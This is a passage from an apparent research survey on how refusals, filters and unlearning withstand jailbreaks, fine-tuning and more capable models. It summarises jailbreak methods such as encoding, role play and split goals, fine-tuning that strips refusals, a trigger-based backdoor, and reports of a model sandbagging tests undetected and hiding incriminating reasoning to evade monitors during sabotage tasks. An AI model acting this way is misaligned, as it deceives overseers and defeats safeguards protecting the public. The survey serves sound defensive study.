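- The remaining 39% to 47% is an upper limit for unspoken suspicion, because other internal changes may contribute to it.

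An evaluator who suppressed these neurons to see how the model behaves when it does not detect that it is being observed would therefore get a misleading result, because about half of the drop in refusals would come from damage to the model's ability to refuse. The detailed results come from a single model with 32 billion parameters, and larger models may be organised differently.

*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) also found that the written remark had a small effect. The researchers compared how a model's reasoning continued with and without a sentence about being tested. In their closest comparison, a sentence about a safety test raised refusals by 3.9 percentage points, while one about a test of ability raised them by 0.8 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The comparison is imperfect because the two sides used different methods of selecting continuations.

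These experiments suggest that evaluators should record how often a model mentions a test, but should not discard those runs and treat the rest as normal behaviour. A model can suspect a test without mentioning it. The type of test it suspects may also matter, since a model has more reason to show caution in a safety test than in a test of ability.

### Safeguards that change after release

An evaluation describes a system on the day of the test, but developers keep adjusting filters afterwards. Marshall and colleagues noticed this when they repeated BioTIER on four models on 2 July 2026, some weeks after the first runs. SecureBio has since begun to repeat the benchmark regularly, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports two further changes.

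| Model | Period | Dangerous prompts refused | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May to July | 45.5% → 73.5% | Within about 2 points |
| GPT-5.5 | May to July | 67.2% → 52.3% | Within about 2 points |
| Grok 4.20 | May to July | 80.2% → 68.0% | Within about 2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May to July | 94.9% → 95.0% | Within about 2 points |
| Grok 4.7 | Early October to early November | 88.5% → about 80% | Slight rise |
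| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October to 5 November | Steady at about 99% | 37.3% → 56.7% |

The changes are too large to be chance. In May, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals all came as text from the model. By July, nearly all of them were blocks by the service, which SecureBio takes as a sign of a new or stricter filter. p had fallen, and a could no longer be measured from outside because the filter now acted before the model could refuse. Someone who saw only the two scores might mistake this for the model becoming more cautious.

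Blocks by the service also caused the changes in Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 improved, answering many more safe questions while still refusing almost every dangerous one. Grok 4.7 became less safe by the benchmark's standard. Users would not have seen a new model name in either case, so a score needs a date as well as a version.

### What to report beside an attack success rate

Publishing the score on harmless requests is the easiest improvement. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this with BioTIER. Beam refused 64.6% of the dangerous prompts, second among 13 models, and responded properly to 97.2% of the safe ones. The report notes that a high refusal rate alone doesn't show how much it hinders legitimate users. Together, the two scores show that Beam doesn't refuse most biology requests, but they don't show which part of the system refuses.

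To let readers judge that, an evaluation should state the following next to its attack success rate:

- The exact model, the surrounding software, the filter settings, the languages and the dates of the test.
- The number of tries at each request, the judge's instructions, and how often the judge agreed with people on a sample.
- Separate counts of blocks by a filter, refusals by the model, safe partial answers, failed attempts, harmful answers, and errors or empty replies.
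- The same counts for harmless requests in the same form.
- The results with filters off and with a helpful-only model, including the prompts, tools and training used to bring out its ability.
- The share of runs in which the model mentioned a test.
- The results for each type of harm as well as the average. In BioTIER, the four models that refused most often still answered up to 83% of the dangerous prompts on one topic, which their averages of about 95% concealed.

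Few outside testers have enough access to provide all of this. If they can't switch off a filter, they can still report how many requests it blocked and give a range for what the model might have done with them. They should leave the cause of those safe outcomes open and not count them as refusals by the model, since it had no chance to refuse.

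## What remains after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change a model's knowledge and which requests it refuses. How much safety remains depends partly on who does the training and what else they control.

- **Open weights:** Anyone can retrain the model on any data, without the developer's knowledge.
- **Hosted fine-tuning:** A customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private copy of the model on its own computers. The customer can send requests to the copy but never receives its weights.
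- **The developer:** The company that made the model can retrain all of it, along with any filters, and often does so to improve a skill such as mathematics.

### Harmless examples that weaken refusal

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it to. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers. They then sent the models 330 requests that broke the providers' rules and had GPT-4 score the answers. The share with the worst possible score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for a small Llama 2 model. When they trained on a small set of openly harmful examples instead, the shares reached about 90% and 80%.

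Later models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on only 100 Alpaca examples, and its attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. For Qwen2.5 7B, it rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. Extra refusal training beforehand did not prevent this. Two versions of the Llama model with such training gave no harmful help at first, but after fine-tuning on the same 100 examples, their attack success rates were 59.6% and 85.7%.

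How much safety remains depends heavily on the fine-tuning method. These figures come from training that adjusted all the weights, which also lowered Llama's score on a general-knowledge test from 68.6% to 55.0%. A gentler method, LoRA, trains only a small set of added weights. With LoRA, the attack success rate was 2.4% after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also found a substantial loss of safety when models learned school mathematics through LoRA. Its proposed remedy, which protects refusal-related activations during training, prevented much of the loss.

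Screening the training data reduces the loss of refusal but doesn't prevent it. Guo and colleagues used a published method to pick the 100 Alpaca examples least likely to interfere with refusal. The attack success rate still rose to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for a random selection.

This kind of fine-tuning seems to damage the link from recognising harm to refusing (L in the earlier formula for a model's willingness, A = 1 − R × L) more than the recognition itself (R). The best evidence is how easily refusal comes back. Ten safety examples were enough to return the attack success rate to zero after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. So few examples could hardly have taught a model from scratch what is harmful. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern in audio models, which could still detect harm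 after fine-tuning had suppressed their refusals.

Guo and colleagues also copied the last layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing. This is little evidence of where the damage began, because the last layer's activations almost completely determine the next word in any model. The researchers checked the repaired models mainly with tests of general knowledge, which would not reveal whether the models had started refusing harmless requests too.

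### Models that argue themselves into helping

Training a model to reason can weaken its refusals in a different way. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) studied nine open-weight models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, that had learned to reason step by step about subjects such as mathematics and programming. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests in StrongREJECT. Afterwards, the rates ranged from 60% to 95%. However, the threshold for harm was low, at a score of around 2 on a scale of 1 to 5.

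In many cases, the model made up an excuse for the user in its reasoning. When asked how to steal shoppers' credit card details, one model wrote that this was a serious crime, but that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences, though nothing in the request suggested it. The model then answered. Such excuses appeared in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, so they explain only part of the damage.

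In more than 85% of the cases with an excuse, the model had already written that the request was harmful or illegal. When asked directly, the models labelled 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe. This labelling result is weak evidence of understanding, because every request in the test was harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

Yong and Bach tested what the excuses do in 102 cases from a model with 7 billion parameters. They had the model rewrite each sentence that contained an excuse until the excuse was gone, then compared the activations after each version. The excuses lowered the model's internal signal of harm and raised its signal of compliance, while the rewritten sentences changed neither very much. Raising the harm signal again after an excuse restored many refusals. In the formula, R starts at 1 and falls while the model is still reasoning, whereas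 in Guo and colleagues' experiments L fails.

The remedy again required little data. Yong and Bach retrained the 7-billion-parameter model from its starting point, adding 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety rules to the original 1,000 science and puzzle problems. The new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and did as well as before in mathematics and science. But about 37% of its safe answers still had an excuse for complying in the reasoning. The model had become less inclined to comply and often refused despite the excuse. A developer can easily add such examples, but anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model without them.

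### The ability that refusal was holding back

How dangerous a model becomes without its refusals depends on what it can do. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, published software for measuring this in open-weight models. The researchers work at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. They estimate a model's effective dangerous ability as

share of dangerous requests answered × share of knowledge questions answered correctly,

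and define the safety gap as the difference in this number before and after someone removes the safeguards. It is close to the earlier product p × a × c, with p = 1 because an open-weight model has no filter that its user must keep.

The knowledge questions come from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of subjects related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The questions are mostly harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them, and the researchers can measure knowledge separately from willingness. They measured willingness with a second set of openly dangerous requests.

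The test covered five Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. With safeguards in place, most of the models answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests. After they were fine-tuned or had the refusal direction removed from their weights, they answered up to 95%. Their accuracy on the biology questions hardly changed, and ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. If both models answered 95% of dangerous requests, their effective dangerous ability would be about 0.52 and 0.81. With safeguards in place, nearly all the models scored below 0.05, so testing them only in that state would have made the largest look about as safe as the smallest.

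The removal of safeguards had some cost. Fine-tuned models gave answers to harmless trivia questions that were typically 10 to 30 percentage points worse, although larger models lost less. Removing the refusal direction, which needs no training, had little effect on quality. (The researchers could not try this on the largest model, which they only fine-tuned.)

The estimate is rough. Random guessing on four-choice questions gets 25% right, so a model with no relevant knowledge would still score 0.25 if it answered every request. Multiplying the two shares also assumes that a model does as well on dangerous requests as on exam questions, though writing a usable plan is probably harder. These problems affect the size of the gap more than its direction. The same growth with model size appeared in the Qwen2.5 family.

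The person who misuses a model need not be the person who removed its safeguards. A company might fine-tune a model for customer service, unknowingly weaken its refusals, and publish it or offer it online. Someone else could then get harmful help from it without doing any training themselves.

### Knowledge left out of pre-training

If a model never had the dangerous knowledge, training it to comply exposes much less. The most thorough test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with and some without text about biology that could help someone make a weapon.

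Their filter has two stages:

1. A program searches every document for terms on a list, which a language model compiled from about 24,000 scientific papers. Documents with fewer than two listed terms stay in the training data. This applies to more than 90% of them.
2. A small classifier reads the rest and removes those that it judges to contain dangerous knowledge. Advice to cover a cough may mention pathogens, for example, but the classifier should let it through.

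The "strong" version removes every document the word list catches, without using the classifier. This is about 8% of documents in the main phase of pre-training and 9% in a shorter final phase. The "weak" version differs only in the final phase, where it uses the classifier and removes about 5%. A word list's mistakes matter less here than in a filter for users' requests, because the model can learn general biology from other documents. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added less than 1% to training computation.

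The models were tested on two versions of the WMDP biology questions. The first was ordinary multiple choice, without the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The second did not show the options together, and the model's answer was the option to which it assigned the highest probability. Guessing gives about 25% on either version. The last column of the table averages four general tests.

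| Training data | Dangerous biology, multiple choice | Dangerous biology, options scored separately | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models scored about 9 or 10 points above chance on the first version of the test and close to chance on the second. The margin on the first version may reflect leftover knowledge or general skill at multiple-choice tests. Filtering barely reduced the models' general ability. The unfiltered model scored only 18 points above chance on the first version, so the experiment shows the removal of a fairly modest amount of knowledge.

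O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of papers on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted this better than models with protection that was added after pre-training, which other researchers had usually undone within a few hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged, but it quickly undid the protection from circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its activations when an unwanted subject comes up.

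In absolute terms, 300 million tokens is not much. The researchers concede that someone equipped to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good training data would be harder to get, because the WMDP tests and their accompanying text collections cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be even harder to assemble. Nobody knows how much of that material an attacker would need.

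A more serious limit is that a model can use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone with the summary of the right scientific paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the model was both fine-tuned and given a helpful document. This confirms the earlier worry about knowledge from outside the weights.

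Filtering also works better for facts than for attitudes. When other researchers removed toxic and generally harmful text from training data, models trained on the filtered data were not consistently harder to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise technical knowledge comes from a small set of documents, whereas a model can comply with a harmful request without such knowledge. If that is right, filtering cannot replace refusal training.

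The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small, and none had been trained as an assistant. There is some evidence that filtering becomes more effective as models get larger. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. In their largest models, this slowed learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in computing power. GRAM's results on size are consistent with this.

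### Knowledge removed after training

Filtering requires a developer to plan ahead and train a new model. Unlearning takes fewer resources, but it may only hide the knowledge, as MaxEnt mostly did in the comparison with GRAM.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used a test that can distinguish hidden knowledge from erased knowledge. They made Llama 3.1 8B unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on 80% of them, and tested it on the other 20%. The facts were chosen to be largely unrelated, so retraining on some should not have taught the model the others. If it recovered those answers anyway, it must still have had most of the knowledge.

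The table compares RMU, a widely used method, with the researchers' best combination of newer methods. RMU pushes a model's activations on the unwanted subject towards a random target.

| Subject | Method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | RMU | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| Cybersecurity | Newer combination | 57.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| Biology | RMU | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
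| Biology | Newer combination | 64.0% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

In cybersecurity, retraining restored about 90% of what RMU had seemed to remove, close to the 88% an earlier study found in 2024. The newer combination lost only 18% of its effect. It also lowered general knowledge scores by less than half a point, compared with 12 points for RMU.

Xiao and colleagues explain the difference through the directions in which a model's activations vary. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation and are common to many texts. Ordinary unlearning mainly changes the activations along these. Retraining on one set of facts then pushes the shared directions back, and other facts return with them. In their simplified analysis, the share of a change that retraining reverses along direction k is about

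1 − exp(−c σₖ² T),

where σₖ² is how much the activations vary along that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. Where σₖ² is large, the share approaches 1 within a few steps. The new method leaves out the dominant directions when it calculates what to change, so more of the unlearning happens where σₖ² is small. Taken alone, the formula predicts slow recovery and not permanent loss, although Xiao and colleagues argue that the corrections along minor directions would also tend to cancel out.

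Other results from late 2026 also indicate that standard unlearning is fragile and that newer methods do better. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model answered 26% of the WMDP biology questions correctly after standard unlearning. Retraining on 60 samples raised this to 63%, but only to 36% when the researchers had added their own protection. The samples came from the same material the model had unlearned, so it is harder to separate old knowledge from new in this test than in Xiao and colleagues'. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) found that some unlearned knowledge returns even after fine-tuning on harmless instructions that don't contain it.

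Unlearning is therefore a better defence than it was in 2024, though it is still easier to trust that a model lacks knowledge if it never learned it. A developer who relies on unlearning should retrain the model and test it again before claiming that it cannot do something.

### Filters and the control of the weights

A filter that reads text does not depend on the model's weights. If a customer fine-tunes a hosted model until it agrees to every request, the provider's classifiers still check each request and answer, because they run on computers the customer does not control. In the formula H = C × P × A, the fine-tuning sets A to 1 but does not change the filter.

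Fine-tuning changes the activations that a probe reads. The signs of harm that survive in fine-tuned models suggest that a probe could keep working, but the provider would have to check it on each customer's copy. Fine-tuning might also teach a model to phrase its answers in ways a text classifier does not recognise.

With open weights, the filter offers no such protection, because the user can leave it out. A separate classifier published with the model is still useful to a company that wants to run the model responsibly.

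A provider of hosted fine-tuning can also intervene before and after the training, by checking the customer's data, adding safety examples, and testing the result. Qi and colleagues found weaknesses in all three in 2023:

- OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 17% of the requests in an openly harmful training set, and the fine-tuning service accepted the whole set. Another set contained nothing openly harmful and passed every check, but still removed most of the model's refusals.
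- Adding 1,000 safety examples to Alpaca lowered the rate of the most harmful answers from 31.8% to 22.1%, still far above the original 5.5%.
- A model trained to misbehave only when a hidden trigger appeared in the request gave the most harmful answers 4.2% of the time without the trigger and 63.3% with it. A safety test that didn't include the trigger would probably have missed the problem.

The researchers told OpenAI about their results before publication, and the service may have changed since, so these figures show what can go wrong, not how often it does today.

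A developer that retrains its own model keeps its filters, but they can hide any weakening of the model's refusals. To detect this, the developer would have to test the model with the filters off after every round of training.

The table compares how the three kinds of safety hold up under each kind of access. The entry for inability under hosted fine-tuning is an inference from the experiments on open weights.

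| | Anyone with open weights | Customer of a hosted service | The developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety from inability** | Fairly durable if pre-training left the knowledge out. Often easy to reverse if the model only unlearned it. Fails if the user supplies the information. | Similar, but the provider can inspect the training data and limit the amount. | Lasts until the developer trains on the missing subject or gives the model access to it. |
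| **Safety from filters** | None, unless the user chooses to run a filter. | Survives changes to the weights. Probes need a new check. | Survives retraining of the model, but the developer can change it or switch it off. |
| **Safety from understanding** | Easy to remove on purpose and easy to weaken by accident, even if the model still recognises harm. | Harmless data can weaken it. Safety examples help, and the provider can test the result. | Training for other skills can weaken it. A small number of safety examples can restore much of it. |

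## What remains when models become more capable

Developers replace their models with more capable ones every few months, and a safeguard that suited the old model may not suit the new one. In an early example, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) tested disguised harmful requests on GPT-4 and a weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some attacks encoded the request, and others asked the model in plain language to play a character without rules. The researchers read the answers themselves and marked them as unclear if the model had not understood the request or missed its point. The table gives the results for 32 requests under one attack of each kind.

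| Disguise | Model | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% | 6% | 91% |
| Code | GPT-4 | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| Role play | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| Role play | GPT-4 | 75% | 19% | 6% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was safe from the encoded requests because it couldn't read them. GPT-4 could read them and gave harmful answers to about a third, compared with 3% when the same requests were undisguised. Greater capability had made GPT-4 somewhat safer than GPT-3.5 Turbo against role play but much less safe against codes.

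### Why refusal can lag behind ability

Wei and colleagues proposed two causes for such failures. The first, which they called competing objectives, is that a model learns to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can set these goals against one another. For example, they may surround a harmful request with harmless-looking instructions that make a refusal awkward to write.

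The second cause is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can learn a skill, such as reading encoded text, without being trained to refuse harmful requests that use it.

Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not solve either problem. Competing objectives come from what the training rewards, which stays the same when the model grows. Mismatched generalisation may get worse, because safety training has to cover every new skill. They concluded that safeguards must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, and called this condition safety-capability parity.

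Training against one known attack did not protect the model from others. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack in the study, and even a harmless request presented the same way. Yet for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of the other attacks succeeded.

However, models can also learn to refuse requests that they have become able to read. Wei and colleagues suggested that GPT-5 might be able to read another code that GPT-4 could not read reliably. In Failure First's later experiment, GPT-5.2 decoded all twelve encoded requests and declined them all. The sample is small, but it shows that learning to read a code need not make a model less safe.

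### How much ability a jailbroken model loses

Even a successful jailbreak can make a model's help worse. The attacks on Claude Opus 4 described earlier reduced its accuracy by between a third and more than half. A loss of that size leaves some safety from inability even after the filters and refusals have failed.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic measured how this loss changes as models improve. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five sets of multiple-choice science questions, most of them about biology. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used codes, and many came from people who had attacked real safeguards. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of prompting the model and kept the best score, since a determined attacker would also look for the best prompt.

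Their measure is relative degradation, the share of its normal accuracy that a model loses:

relative degradation = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak / accuracy without it).

Suppose a model correctly answers 80 of 100 questions normally but only 60 under a jailbreak. Its relative degradation is 1 − 60/80, or 25%. A weaker model that falls from 40 to 20 also loses 20 correct answers, but its relative degradation is 50%.

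The table shows the results for the study's weakest and strongest models, with Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort. The jailbroken scores are averages over all 28 attacks.

| Test | Haiku 4.5: normal → jailbroken | Loss | Opus 4.6: normal → jailbroken | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 64.6% → 39.1% | 39.5% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 5.5% |
| WMDP biology | 82.2% → 55.1% | 33.0% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 2.3% |
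| Virology (VCT) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 31.7% | 71.9% → 67.4% | 6.3% |
| ProtocolQA | 53.7% → 37.5% | 30.2% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 0% |
| CloningScenarios | 57.6% → 39.7% | 31.1% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 24.5% |
| **Average** | | **33.1%** | | **7.7%** |

Most of Opus 4.6's average loss comes from CloningScenarios, which asks about long laboratory procedures. On the other four tests, it lost only about 3.5% on average. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 also did better on every test than Haiku 4.5 without a jailbreak, so an attacker would learn more by jailbreaking the stronger model than by asking the weaker one directly.

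Much of the difference comes from the ability to decode. In transcripts from GPQA Diamond, Claude Opus 4.5 could read several codes that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks without codes already reduce performance very little in models more capable than Haiku 4.5.

Losses are larger on tasks that need more reasoning. Across all the models, they averaged 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, where reasoning before answering raises normal accuracy by about 25 points, and 12.0% on the WMDP questions, where it adds only about one point. Five tests are too few to establish the pattern, and they differ in other ways too.

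A preliminary experiment with agents supports the same conclusion. A helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 lost 40% of its score on long biology tasks under nine jailbreaks, compared with 8% to 15% on the question sets. But the agents often stopped using the code they had been told to use, and an attacker who adapted the jailbreaks more carefully might lose less performance.

The strongest attack in the study got past Anthropic's classifiers nearly every time and hardly reduced the models' accuracy. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making models less capable when they write a safety case. Before claiming that a jailbroken model is less dangerous, a developer should measure the loss of ability for that model, jailbreak and task. The study covers only Claude models and uses harmless questions as a stand-in for harmful ones. Most of its jailbreaks also fail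 against current filters. These limits make the exact figures uncertain, but they are no reason to assume a larger loss.

### Where inability has ended

Incompetence protected the web agents in WASP only until better models arrived, and the same has now happened with more dangerous abilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that leading models overtook PhD-level experts on open-ended biology questions in 2024 and now beat them by up to 60%. In one of its studies, non-experts who used AI to plan a laboratory procedure with viruses had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan as those who had only the internet.

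In September 2026, Anthropic judged that the model behind Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The model's inability therefore still provides some safety against new weapons, but Anthropic no longer claims that it does so for known ones.

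OpenAI's assessments of cybersecurity changed even faster. The company first treated a model as having "High" ability in February 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that it could not rule out the next level, "Critical", for a model called Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. A model reaches the Critical level if it can do either of the following:

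- find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every level of severity, in many well-protected and important systems without human help
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

In expert tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on the user's computer. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that no earlier model had received OpenAI's Critical rating.

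The companies both set and apply these thresholds. Even so, a finding that a model has crossed one is usually more reliable than a finding that it has not, because failing a test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. That evidence may become weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra, reports that when researchers told the model to underperform in tests, it could do so without being detected.

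Both companies now rely on other safeguards in these fields. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned in June that without safeguards, people could use Fable 5's abilities to cause serious damage. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) said the cybersecurity and biology safeguards were the reason the company could offer Fable 5.2 to everyone.

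Smaller and cheaper models may still be unable to do the most dangerous tasks, but probably not for long. The UK AI Security Institute points out that the cost of building a model with a given ability has fallen quickly. In late 2025, it estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the leading closed ones. An ability that a developer restricts with filters this year may therefore appear next year in a model that anyone can run without filters.

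### Whether understanding grows with capability

A more capable model might recognise harm that a weaker one would miss. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this idea in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, which covered more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. They first fine-tuned 22 open models to stop refusing, so that these could serve as attackers. The attackers then tried to get harmful help from 29 target models, using four automated methods and up to 25 tries at each of 50 requests.

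The researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Better attackers succeeded more often, and better targets were mostly harder to break. What predicted success best for a given target was the gap between the two scores:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score),

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. For the typical target, the attack success rate (ASR) follows

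logit(ASR) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

The strongest attackers scored about 62% on MMLU-Pro. By this formula, such an attacker would succeed on about 68% of requests against a target that scores 40%, 31% against one with the same score, and 9% against one that scores 80%.

People may find it harder to jailbreak models that are more capable than they are. But a model already in use can become less safe even if it doesn't change, because anyone can use a newer open model to attack it.

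The formula doesn't prove that capability itself makes a model safer. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so either could explain the trend. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores predicted, probably because of their safety training. Panfilov and colleagues also tested methods such as persuasion, role play and splitting up a request, but not encoded requests, where a new ability is most likely to create a new weakness.

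Comparing models within one family reduces some of these problems. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded on 70.8% of requests to the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, and 12.6% of requests to the largest, with 72 billion. The rate fell similarly for the Llama models, from 65.6% to 17.4%.

Disguising a request raised the attacker's odds of success by a similar factor at every model size. For the largest Qwen2.5 model, the disguise raised the success rate from 1.8% to 12.6%, multiplying the odds by about 8. Across all twelve models in the study, the odds rose by a factor of 6 to 18. The larger models were safer without the disguise, but they were at most slightly better at seeing through it.

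Other studies do not find a steady improvement with size. In *JailBound* (2026), the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was easier to jailbreak than the smaller and larger versions tested, and the same was true of medium-sized models in two other families. *HARC* (2026) reports that larger base models comply with jailbreaks more often, and attributes this to their better understanding of the attacker's prompt. The earlier experiments with tools also had mixed results. Refusals rose with size in the Llama models but fell in Qwen3 and Gemma.

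Tests of leading systems by skilled people suggest that the developer's effort matters most. The UK AI Security Institute used data from a public competition to compare models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attack. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, noted that more capable models did only slightly better.

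Targeted work by developers seems to have had a much larger effect. The institute's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one system, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. Davies credits separate classifiers and extra safety training for improvements like this. His team needed about five hours to jailbreak a single model for biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The model was the same in both cases, so its general intelligence can't explain the difference.

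The same is true of differences between companies. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models varied more than a hundredfold. These results cover whole systems, though, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from better filters and how much from better judgement by the model.

GPT-6 Astra is the best example of understanding that improves along with capability. The model itself refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its less capable predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also handled unsafe requests more safely in general and refused fewer harmless ones, so it did not improve simply by refusing more. But OpenAI credits new training techniques for the greater resistance to jailbreaks, and has not published a comparison that separates their effect from that of capability.

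In the earlier formula for a model's willingness, A = 1 − R × L, greater capability can plausibly raise R, the chance that the model recognises harm. There is no similar reason to expect it to raise L, the chance that recognition leads to refusal, because L depends on what the developer trains the model to do. A developer who relies on understanding therefore has to extend refusal training to each new ability, including new languages, codes and tools.

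### A filter that stays the same while the model improves

Making a model more capable can give attackers more ways to get past its filter, even if the filter works as well as before. An attacker needs to put a harmful request in a form that the model understands but the filter does not recognise as harmful. If the model learns to understand new forms while still understanding the old ones, and the filter stays the same, the number of forms an attacker can use may rise but cannot fall.

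This problem is more ordinary than the one in the theorem on weak filters, which concerns disguises that any filter much faster than the model would fail to detect. Here the filter hasn't learned something that the model has. The UK AI Security Institute gives the example of an attacker and a model communicating in a language or code that a weaker monitor does not understand.

The problem is worse in light of Zhu and colleagues' results. When a filter misses a disguised request, a weak model will often answer it poorly, while a strong model answers almost as well as usual, and its answer can do more damage. A filter with a constant error rate therefore lets through more serious harm as the model improves.

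Developers can respond by training the filter on new disguises or using a larger classifier. They can also add a probe, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6. But a probe must be retrained for each new model, because the parts of a model involved in refusal can differ with its size.

Another response is to block more. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers because the model was more capable, and accepted that they would stop some harmless work. Better classifiers can prevent some of these mistaken blocks. Fable 5.1's safeguards produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, although they still triggered more often than those of the less capable Claude Opus 5.

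Some monitors read a model's written reasoning to catch harmful actions, and they can become less effective as models become more capable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers instructed Astra to avoid detection during sabotage tasks, it sometimes evaded the company's monitors. Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol in ordinary tests, but the violations that remain may be harder for OpenAI's monitors to catch.

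## What remains against new attacks

Developers train models and filters on the attacks they know about, so an attacker has good reason to look for something new. An attack can be new in three ways:

- **A new form** changes how a request looks but not what it asks for. The attacker might translate it, write it in another alphabet or put it in code.
- **A new persuasive strategy** gives the model a reason to help, such as a claim that the user is a safety inspector or a novelist.
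- **A split goal** divides a harmful task into questions that each look harmless. The attacker puts the answers together afterwards.

### What each kind of safety should resist

Safety from inability should resist persuasion best, because no argument can give a model knowledge that it lacks. It also protects against requests written in a new form for as long as the model can't read that form. Splitting a goal into parts is more of a threat. The model will still fail at any part that requires the missing knowledge, but if its weakness is in planning, it may manage every step once the attacker has drawn up the plan.

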